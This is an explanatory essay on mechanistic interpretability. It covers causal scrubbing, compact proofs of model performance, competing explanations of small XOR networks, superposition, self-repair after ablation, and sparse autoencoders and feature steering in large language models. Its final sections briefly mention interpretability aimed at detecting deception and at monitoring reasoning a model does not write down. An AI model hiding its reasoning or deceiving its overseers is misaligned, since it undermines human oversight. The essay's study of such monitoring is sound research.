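A circuit names the parts that matter without saying what each of them computes. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a test for claims of that kind. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, starts with a hypothesis about what each part represents and then replaces activations in every way that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true. For the roll (5, 6, 2) and the correct hypothesis, the test works like this:

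1. Replace A's activation with its activation on another roll whose first die is above 3, such as (4, 1, 1).
2. Replace B's activation with its activation on another roll whose second die is above 3, such as (2, 5, 6).
3. Replace C's activation with its activation on any roll at all.
4. Run D on these replacements and compare its answer with the right answer for the original roll.

D still says yes, and the same procedure gives the right answer for every other roll, so the network keeps 100% of its performance.

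Under the false hypothesis that only the first die matters, B's activation can come from any roll. When the first die is above 3, the network is still always right. Otherwise its answer depends on the second die of an unrelated roll and is right half the time, so accuracy falls to 75%. Replacing everything at random would give 62.5%, so the false hypothesis recovers (75 − 62.5) / (100 − 62.5), or a third, of the performance.

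Redwood resamples activations because zeros and averages can be values that don't normally occur in the network. An activation from another input is a normal value but carries no information about the current input.

On a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced, two partial hypotheses recovered 88% and 84% of performance, and a more specific one that combined them recovered 72%. More specific hypotheses permit more replacements, so they have more ways to fail. Redwood also tested a popular account of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. If the text contains "AB" and later reaches "A" again, they raise the score of "B". This account recovered only 35% of performance, and Redwood had to add several more pathways to reach 86%.

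A false hypothesis can still pass. If the first and third dice always matched in the available data, the claim that A represents the third die would permit exactly the same replacements as the true one. It is also unclear how good 72% or 86% is, and within a few months people inside the project had doubts about this too. In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, described the work's core contribution as negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability. Shlegeris doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size. The record is better for toy models. One respondent had tested the explanation of modular addition in a similar way and found that it held up well.

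### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

A mathematical proof gives a number that is easier to interpret. Running the dice network on all 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 rolls would prove that it is always right, and this requires no explanation of how it works. Someone who knows the design could confirm from the weights that D ignores C, then check A on six values, B on six, and D on the four combinations of their outputs. These 16 checks would prove the same thing. If they were wrong about the design, the shorter proof would fail or prove less.

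*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) scores explanations by using them to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some value. A good explanation allows a short proof, which takes little computation to check, and a tight bound, which is close to the network's actual accuracy. Causal scrubbing fills the unexplained parts of the network with random values, whereas a proof must assume the values that would lower accuracy the most, because it has to hold whatever those parts do.

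Their networks read four numbers from 0 to 63 and report the largest. Each is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward layer. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. The networks pay about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number just below it, so the largest one dominates, and they copy whatever they attend to. With this explanation the researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, including brute force. Three of them show the pattern:

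| Proof | Knowledge of the network it uses | Operations to check | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The network's separate pathways, and the fact that order hardly matters | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also, that attention grows with the size of the number | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof takes much less computation because it only checks sequences with at most three different numbers. Attention forms a weighted average, so if none of the smaller numbers can outweigh the largest by itself, no mixture of them can either.

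Across all the strategies, shorter proofs gave looser bounds. Among certain proofs of similar length, the bound tended to be tighter for networks whose attention weights were closer to the idealised pattern. A loose bound can therefore mean that the explanation is only approximately true of the network.

It can also mean that nobody knows how the small leftover errors combine. When Gross and colleagues simplified each weight matrix separately, the actual combined error stayed small. But they could not rule out that the errors would reinforce one another, which would make the total orders of magnitude larger, so the proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. One alternative would be to estimate what typically happens, which needs no proof, instead of guaranteeing the worst case.

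The same group then took on a feed-forward layer. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add modulo 59 by the Pizza method. Earlier work had described what the feed-forward layer outputs, but had checked this by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons compute an integral, much as a student estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. For a frequency *k*, in radians per unit, the integral is

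∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a*+*b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a*+*b*−*c*)),

with φ running once around the circle. Each neuron has its own angle φ and contributes one rectangle. The cosine on the right is largest when *c* is the correct answer. The explanation requires the angle in a neuron's output weights to be twice the angle in its input weights, and in the network they studied most closely this was almost exactly so.

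In that network, the sum of rectangles differed from the true integral by only 3–5%. The proof avoided running the network on every addition problem, and its number of steps was proportional to the number of neurons and possible answers. However, it could only guarantee an error below 48–70%, depending on the frequency. Any bound below 100% is informative, but these bounds are far above the actual error. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding, since they couldn't efficiently show how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel.

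### What should an explanation compress?

Gross and colleagues treat a short proof as a sign of understanding. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* on LessWrong, the interpretability researcher argued that it is too early to worry about length. He understood how the language model GPT-4 could talk no better than a seventeenth-century scholar would understand how a Toyota Corolla could move. The scholar should first learn what a combustion engine is, and has no use yet for a description of every plate and cable. Bushnaq had no gears-level model of how any machine could talk, and wanted a sketch of a talking program that a person could write by hand.

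A co-author of *Compact Proofs* replied that Bushnaq was considering the wrong length, because an explanation should compress the full record of the program running on all its training data, rather than the list of weights. Each network that finds the largest of four numbers has only 8,320 weights, but establishing its accuracy by running it takes about 140 trillion operations. A complete list of weights is therefore compact, but it doesn't shorten the work of finding out how the network behaves in general.

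But shortness alone doesn't make an explanation good. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that a zip file compresses data without obviously making it easier to understand.

The co-author also thought that a scholar who knew about sparks and burning fuel could follow a frame-by-frame account of the car and would eventually accept that it can move. The remaining task would be to put the account in a form the scholar could hold in mind. But Bushnaq already knew that GPT-4 talks and that it does so by arithmetic, so the whole difficulty was finding an account that a person could hold in mind.

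Other participants doubted that a language model has anything like an engine to discover. One guessed that a short sketch would be disappointing and that an illuminating account would be tremendously complex. Another asked how long the handwritten program could be and how much performance it could lose. Without these limits, nobody could say whether a proposed sketch had succeeded. Several suggested starting with the TinyStories models, which write simple children's stories and have as few as one or two layers.

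### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether more than one explanation of a network could pass a strict test. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to try every circuit.

They first ran each possible circuit by itself, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. Then they looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate so that the labels agreed with the activations, and found about 536 ways per circuit on average. There can be many labelings because an activation can take several values, and someone has to decide which count as 0 and which as 1. For example, the counting unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂) in the XOR network A described earlier takes the values 0, 1 and 2. If only the value 0 counts as "off", the unit computes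 OR. If both 0 and 1 count as "off", it computes AND. In network A, one can work out the output from the labels only if the unit is read as OR, but in a network with more neurons, both readings may work.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from algorithms to neurons. They took two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. The other checks whether only the first input is on or only the second is. For each step, they looked for neurons that might carry it out, and tested the match by making the same change to both. If the match is right, the algorithm and the network should then give the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

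Larger networks had more competing explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond four did not noticeably reduce it further.

These counts somewhat overstate the problem. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons implement the algorithm. Also, running a circuit by itself tests only its faithfulness. On rolls with both dice above 3, A and D form a perfect circuit in the dice network, and so do B and D, but each fails the completeness test. That test would probably eliminate many of the 85 circuits too, but it would not help choose among the hundreds of labellings of a single circuit.

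One possible response is to accept that a network has many valid explanations. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different basic entities but make the same predictions.

One can also judge explanations only by how useful they are for prediction and control, without asking which is true. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warned that patching a direction in activation space can change the output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. According to Méloux and colleagues, defenders of one method replied that their explanations could still predict and manipulate the network's behaviour. That is a fair defence if prediction and control are all one wants.

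Prediction is a demanding standard, but Wang and colleagues met it in one case. Their circuit relies on detecting which name appears twice, so they added a sentence that also repeated the other name. The share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23%, although they admit that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Even a successful prediction is weak evidence for a claim about a model's internals if people who know nothing about those internals can predict the result equally well.

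The remaining option is to add criteria. In the XOR experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a detailed one. It requires an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify leaving any part out. Geiger (2025) uses it to describe activation patching, causal scrubbing and circuit analysis in common terms, and to define degrees of faithfulness.

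### Is there one true explanation?

Whether extra criteria should be expected to single out one explanation is partly a philosophical question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that there is one to find. In their view, the computations that lead from a trained network's inputs to its outputs already form an ideal explanation of its behaviour, and researchers should try to extract it. Matching the network's outputs is therefore not enough. The intermediate results of the explanation must also match the network's activations, layer by layer. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations with four properties:

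- **Model-level:** the explanation is about the network itself, rather than the product or task that people use it for.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that are really in the network, and is more than a story that satisfies the listener.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it traces how one step inside the network produces the next, instead of reporting correlations.
- **Falsifiable:** an experiment could show that it is wrong.

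The statistical model of Wentworth's gearbox is falsifiable, since the wheel might turn the other way than the model predicts, but it is neither ontic nor causal-mechanistic. A wrong claim about the number of gears could have all four properties. The definition describes the kind of explanation to look for, but experiments are needed to determine which one is correct.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the assumption that a network has a single correct division into parts. Biologists explain living things through mechanisms at several levels, including organs, cells and molecules. The most useful level depends on the purpose, so detecting deception may require dividing a network into different parts than controlling its outputs would. Williams and colleagues also object to treating the study of behaviour as a rival to the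 study of mechanisms. Careful tests of how a network handles unusual inputs, and of where it fails, can provide evidence of a particular algorithm, as when the input (½, ½) distinguished the two XOR networks.

This pluralism doesn't solve the problem that Méloux and colleagues found, because they fixed the purpose and level of description in advance and still found rival explanations. But two rivals at the same level will often predict different results, for example when a certain neuron fails. Testing that neuron is then more informative than computing another general score on which both might do well. If both explanations predict the same result for every possible intervention, the choice between them matters little. Researchers can try every combination of failures in a network with six hidden neurons, but the 26 heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues studied have about 67 million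 possible subsets, of which they could test only a small sample.

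## Why are large networks so hard to explain?

Wang and colleagues found 26 heads in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, that account for a single behaviour, completing a sentence with the right name. Today's largest models have thousands of times as many weights. But size is only part of the difficulty, since a huge network that applied one simple rule would be easy to explain. There are several other problems, and they need different remedies.

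### Too much to write down

Modular addition follows a rule, so a few lines of trigonometry cover all 12,769 questions. Much of the information stored in a language model follows no such rule. For example, nobody could work out that Honus Wagner played baseball from the sports that other people played. Separate facts like this do badly on Valentine's third test, because someone who forgot one could not recover it from the rest. Even a perfectly clear account of how a model looks up facts would therefore leave a very long table of facts to write down.

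Larger models also use more parts at once. The LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many feed-forward neurons a model must keep on each token to hold the rise in its loss to 2.9% or less. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, even though the share needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models got larger. An explanation of one prediction would have to cover all of these neurons, or show that they fall into a few groups.

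In 2025, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* estimated that understanding the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. AI agents could do much of this work, so the amount of material may be the easiest obstacle to overcome. More work helps much less if the parts under study have no clear meaning of their own.

### More features than dimensions

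Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this by supposing that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that very small networks really do this. Their network squeezes a list of *n* feature values, *x*, into a shorter list of *m* numbers and then tries to recover the original:

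hidden numbers = W*x*

output = ReLU(WᵀW*x* + *b*).

Each column of W, the table of weights, is the direction that represents one feature. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and *b* is a list of constants. An entry of WᵀW measures how much two features' directions overlap, and is zero if they are perpendicular. The features are sparse, meaning each is zero most of the time. When a feature is not zero, it takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between output and input, with more weight on the more important features.

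Suppose a network has to reproduce two features from only one hidden number. With W = [1, −1] and *b* = 0, the hidden number is *x₁* − *x₂*. If only the first feature is present, at 0.8, the hidden number is 0.8 and the outputs are ReLU(0.8) = 0.8 and ReLU(−0.8) = 0, which is correct. If only the second is present, at 0.8, the hidden number is −0.8 and the outputs are 0 and 0.8, which is also correct. If both are present at 0.8, they cancel and the network outputs two zeros.

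The alternative is to use the hidden number for the first feature alone and always guess the average value of the second. If the features are equally important and each is present with probability *p*, the average squared error is *p*²/3 when they share the number and *p*/3 − *p*²/4 when they don't. Sharing is better whenever *p* is below 4/7, and at *p* = 0.1 its error is about nine times smaller because the two features rarely occur together. Sharing requires the ReLU, because without it the first feature alone would give the outputs 0.8 and −0.8. Elhage and colleagues found that purely linear networks never store more features than they have dimensions.

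They also trained networks to represent five features of differing importance with only two hidden numbers. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones as directions at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

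In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31, while the others overlap by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. Setting every constant in *b* to −0.31 removes the overlap between neighbours:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only feature 1 present: WᵀW*x* | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Output | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
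| Features 1 and 3 present: WᵀW*x* | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Output | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that occurs alone appears in the output, though somewhat weakened. But when features 1 and 3 occur together, the output shows only feature 2, which is absent from the input. Each of the two hidden numbers changes with at least four of the five features, so a researcher who studied the numbers one at a time would find no clear meaning in either.

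Two dimensions leave little room for different directions, but a large network has thousands of dimensions. Only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular in *n* dimensions, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with *n*. We can see why by choosing directions at random, with each of their *n* coordinates set to +1 or −1. The cosine of the angle between two of them is the number of coordinates on which they agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by *n*. Whether they agree on a given coordinate is like a coin toss, so with 10,000 coordinates the cosine is typically around 0.01. For it to be above 0.1 or below −0.1, they would have to agree or disagree on more than 5,500 coordinates, and the chance of that is less than one in 10²¹. Among 70 billion random directions, the expected number of pairs with such a cosine is therefore less than one. So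 there must be a set of 70 billion directions that are all within 6° of perpendicular to one another.

Superposition works only if few features are active on any given input. A hundred active features would typically disturb the reading of another by about 0.1, but 10,000 would disturb it by about 1, which is as large as the signal itself.

If large networks do this, explaining them requires finding the feature directions before tracing how the features interact, and a list of the neurons doesn't show how many features there are or what their directions are. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results would carry over to real networks. Finding polysemantic neurons doesn't settle the matter, because, as the Alignment Forum essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, they can occur without superposition. If one neuron carries the sum of two features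 and another carries their difference, both neurons respond to both features, yet the feature directions are perpendicular and two neurons are enough to represent them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued in October 2026 that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image network that first made it popular.

### Other parts compensate

Ablation often understates what a part of a language model does, because other parts make up for some of the loss. In the name task, three heads normally copy the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues knocked them out, other heads that normally don't copy the name began to do so. The researchers suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, had led the model to develop these backups.

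McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a model with 7 billion weights that had never been trained with dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that required a fact and disabled its layers one by one. After they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often raised the score of the same answer by more than before. The late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses restored most of the lost score. It is unclear why training produces these responses, since layers are not removed in normal use. McGrath and colleagues guessed that gradient descent might occasionally break parts of a network during training, which would make backups useful, but they did not test this.

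Networks can also compensate for the loss of a single attention head. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) compared how much a head adds directly to the right token's score with how much the score falls when the head is removed. If the head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. They found this self-repair on ordinary text in models of several sizes and families, but the amount varied enormously from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so the score rose when the head was removed.

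Perhaps 30% of the measured repair came from the normalization step, in which a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before computing the final scores. A head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream larger, so removing that head makes the divisor smaller and the remaining contributions larger. Suppose the right token's score is 10, a head supplies 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes the remaining contributions 2% larger. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. The head appears to contribute only 0.31, although no other part of the network has changed what it does.

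Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. They asked four models whether simple statements were true, and found that one or two neurons in each model carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They then weakened the signal in these core neurons by degrees instead of deleting it. For most of the later neurons and directions they examined, the contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

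contribution = own part + γ × strength of the core signal,

where the strength is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. A negative γ makes the later part a brake. Suppose the core adds 2 to the verdict and a brake with γ = −0.5 and no part of its own subtracts 0.5, for a total of 1.5. Removing the core's signal also releases the brake, so the verdict falls by 1.5 instead of 2. It looks as if something has stepped in to save 0.5, but the brake was at work all along.

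Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were brakes. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well, with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. If a direction switched on only above a certain strength, its contribution would have stayed flat and then jumped.

This makes compensation look much more orderly, at least for one kind of question, but the account may be incomplete. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablates ten heads that retrieve the answer in the older model GPT-2 XL and reports 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that had been suppressing the answer and now suppressed it less. Another 0.51 came from the remaining components, which together supported the answer more than before.

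Ablation measures how well a network performs after a part is removed, which can differ a lot from what that part did in the intact network. In Wentworth's gearbox the two match, because no spare gear moves into place when one is removed. An explanation of a language model has to cover both what each part does and how the other parts respond to its absence.

### Other inputs, other jobs

The results of patching and ablation also depend on which inputs a researcher chooses. Induction heads are known for continuing repeated sequences, but in the name task Wang and colleagues found them signalling that a name had occurred twice, which led later heads to ignore it. A description of these heads based only on repeated sequences would have been accurate but would have missed this role.

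Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in the AI Frontiers article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, describe cases where explanations held up poorly when the inputs changed. In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT. When they used a different collection of text, the neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentences. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months identifying the parts that a 70-billion-weight model used for one task. Those parts performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so other parts must have been involved too.

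Sometimes a neuron that seems to do unrelated jobs when described by its inputs does a single job when described by its output. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 raises the score of "John" both when a prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, note that an automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John. But a researcher who had tested the neuron only on religious texts would have had no reason to suspect that it also responds to prompts about the password-cracking tool.

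### A chip that engineers already understood

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested such methods on a system that definitely has a good explanation, the MOS 6502 processor. It was used in the Apple I, and a nearly identical chip ran the Atari video game system. Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding the contents of two registers, which are small stores for numbers. The adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording used a simulation that showed them the state of every wire and all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to see whether these would recover what the students know.

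"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" tested a simulated chip by damaging its transistors one at a time and checking whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Damage to any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and damage to any of another 200 stopped two of them. A further 186 transistors were each necessary for exactly one game. These transistors belong to simple circuits such as adders and aren't specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the results that one of them is a "Donkey Kong transistor".

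The other methods also produced plausible findings. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, although none had a direct role in setting it. An analysis of which regions influence which others got some connections right, but missed an obvious one in Pitfall. Jonas and Kording also summarised the activity of all the transistors with six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but knowing about them doesn't explain how the chip computes. None of the methods recovered the hierarchy of instructions, adders and gates.

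The comparison with neural networks is imperfect. Jonas and Kording chose the games but could not control which operation the chip was carrying out at a given moment. They thought that damaging transistors would have been far more informative if they could have made the chip repeat one operation. Interpretability researchers come closer to this control, since they can write prompts that differ in a single word. Activation patching also tests more specific claims than breaking one part at a time. The study still shows that complete data and the ability to destroy any part are not enough to explain how a system works. Jonas and Kording suggest that it would have helped to know that processors contain adders, because they could then have looked for one. The researchers who explained modular addition similarly knew what to look for once they saw sines and cosines, but nobody has a comparable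 list of the parts needed to write an essay.

### Are large networks too complex for mechanisms?

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the search for mechanisms is a mistake in principle because large networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through many weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott also think large networks get their power from this complexity.

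They then point out that people want an explanation to be detailed enough to capture what the network does, yet short enough for a person to grasp, and that these aims conflict. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A summary could keep the main patterns, but it would lose the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons instead, and using them to monitor and adjust a model's behaviour.

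The argument about length holds for the full contents of a model. Modular addition supports it, since anyone who understands that network can replace it with a one-line program. But a person doesn't have to hold a whole explanation in mind at once. Engineers understand a chip with 3,510 transistors by thinking about a few modules, and they look inside one when they need its details. Each level of the explanation is short, even though the whole is long, and someone with a question about an unusual case can trace that case down through the levels. Similarly, an account of how a model retrieves facts can be brief even though the model stores a great many of them.

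Complex systems can still have gears, and the weather is an example. Forecasters ignore single molecules, but their models describe how pressure, heat and moisture move air from place to place, and measurements can refute those descriptions. The comparison with weather is therefore a reason to avoid choosing parts that are too small, but not a reason to think there are no parts worth finding. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, writing in a joint project of five research organisations, accept that AI models are complex systems whose mechanisms nobody programmed on purpose. They conclude that studying these models should resemble biology, a field that has explained many mechanisms.

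Even so, practice has moved somewhat towards Hendrycks and Hiscott's view. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by decomposing them, but now puts more effort into near-term safety work and into studying models "at different levels of abstraction". Lindsey's reasons are mostly urgent needs, such as investigating misbehaviour and monitoring reasoning that a model doesn't write down, so the change is only weak evidence that full decomposition is impossible.

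The comparison with brains also leaves out how much easier a network is to study. Researchers can read every weight and activation and, as McGrath and colleagues point out, quickly carry out long chains of interventions. They can also rerun the network on the same input with one number changed. Jonas and Kording had similar access to their chip and still failed to explain how it worked, so access alone doesn't answer the objection, but it lets researchers test a good hypothesis once they have one.

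The reply about levels assumes that each level can be understood without the one below. Chips are designed to make this true. An adder's output depends only on its inputs, so an engineer can ignore what is inside it. Gradient descent has no rule that favours such self-contained parts, and if every part of a network depended slightly on every other, no level could be understood on its own. There is some evidence against this extreme. When McGrath and colleagues disabled an attention layer, the other attention layers mostly behaved as before, apart from one that compensated. But a layer contains millions of weights, and the experiment doesn't show whether the parts inside it are equally independent.

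## Can features learned by a second network serve as the parts?

Since 2023, researchers have mainly used sparse autoencoders to find the feature directions of large networks. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

The method relies on a linear view of features, in which each feature is a direction in activation space, a stronger feature extends further along its direction, and an activation vector is the sum of these contributions. Some representations fit this view poorly. The networks that add numbers arrange them around a circle, so the natural unit is a position in a plane rather than a single direction.

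### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder handles an activation vector *x* in three steps:

1. The encoder computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary: *fᵢ* = ReLU(*wᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*). Each entry works like a ReLU neuron, with its own weights *wᵢ* and constant *bᵢ*.
2. The resulting list of strengths is the sparse code, in which nearly all the numbers are zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each strength by its entry's direction and adds up the results, together with a constant: *x̂* = *f₁d₁* + *f₂d₂* + … + *c*.

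Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to minimise

loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f₁* + *f₂* + …).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. All directions have length 1, because otherwise longer directions could make the strengths, and therefore the penalty, arbitrarily small.

Suppose a network's activation has only two numbers. It is (3, 0) when the text mentions something blue, (0, 4) when it mentions a square, and (3, 4) when it mentions a blue square. A dictionary with three entries could have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and compute their strengths as ReLU(*x₁* − *x₂*), ReLU(*x₂* − 2*x₁*) and ReLU(2*x₁* + 1.5*x₂* − 7):

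| Activation | "Blue" | "Square" | "Blue square" | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | (3, 0) |
| (0, 4) | 0 | 4 | 0 | (0, 4) |
| (3, 4) | 0 | 0 | 5 | (3, 4) |

The first two entries could also have reconstructed (3, 4) perfectly, with strengths 3 and 4. But their penalty would have been 7λ instead of 5λ, so training favours the third entry whether or not the network itself treats "blue square" as a unit.

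The penalty also makes the strengths too small. With λ = 1, lowering the 5 to 4.5 adds 0.25 to the error but takes 0.5 off the penalty. Newer designs avoid this. A TopK autoencoder keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the others to zero, while a JumpReLU autoencoder sets a strength to zero only if it is below a learned threshold. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses these two designs to study recent Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

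### From 512 neurons to millions of features

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and mostly studied one with 4,096. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) developed the approach independently.

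The features come without names. To name one, a researcher or a language model reads the passages that activate it and guesses what they have in common. A language model that sees only the proposed name then predicts the feature's activation on new text, and the name scores well if the predictions match the actual activations. One feature in the small model seemed to represent Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature, and 98% of those that activated it strongly. The neuron that most closely tracked this feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. One of the researchers rated features and neurons without knowing which was which, and could form no hypothesis about the median neuron but a confident, specific one about the median feature.

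A name based on a feature's inputs could still misdescribe what the feature does. Researchers test the name by steering, which means setting the feature to a chosen strength while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as expected from the name. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) steered features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chatbot model. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle of its residual stream, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

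One feature responded to the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, to division by zero and to other mistakes in code, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When Templeton and colleagues raised its activation to three times the maximum, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they made the activation strongly negative, the model responded to faulty code with the output that a correct version would have produced. Another feature was active on functions that add numbers. Steering with it made the model give 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and describe the function as computing a sum.

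These strengths are far outside the normal range, so the experiments show only what a direction can do. Removing a feature at its ordinary strength is a fairer test of what it usually does. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". The two features whose removal most lowered the probability of "sad" relative to "happy" represented a wish to be alone and sadness. This looks like an intermediate step in the model's reasoning, and nobody had specified it when training the autoencoder.

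### What the dictionary leaves out

If the features were all the parts, the model would work as before when its real activations were replaced with their reconstructions. In the one-layer model, the 4,096 features preserved 79% of the feed-forward layer's contribution to performance. The largest dictionary preserved 94.5%.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports similar figures for GPT-2 small. A dictionary of 768 features recovered 91.5% of the performance that the model loses when the residual stream is set to zero, and one 128 times larger recovered 98.0%. This measure is lenient, because zeroing the residual stream partway through the model erases everything it has computed about the text up to that point.

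A dictionary can also miss rare concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. A concept was likely to have its own feature only if its frequency in the text was at least roughly one divided by the number of live features. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live features. The dictionary might still capture a concept that lacks its own feature, since a few broader features can together identify a particular city.

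### Different dictionaries, different parts

Larger dictionaries also split concepts that smaller ones already cover. The smallest Claude dictionary has one San Francisco feature, which splits into two in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest. This splitting would be harmless if it only added detail.

Absorption is more misleading. In the example above, the "blue" entry is inactive on a blue square because a more specific entry is active instead, so anyone who used the "blue" entry to detect blue things would miss the square ones. Something similar happened in the one-layer model, where the main Arabic feature did not respond to the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"). Another Arabic feature was active in exactly those places.

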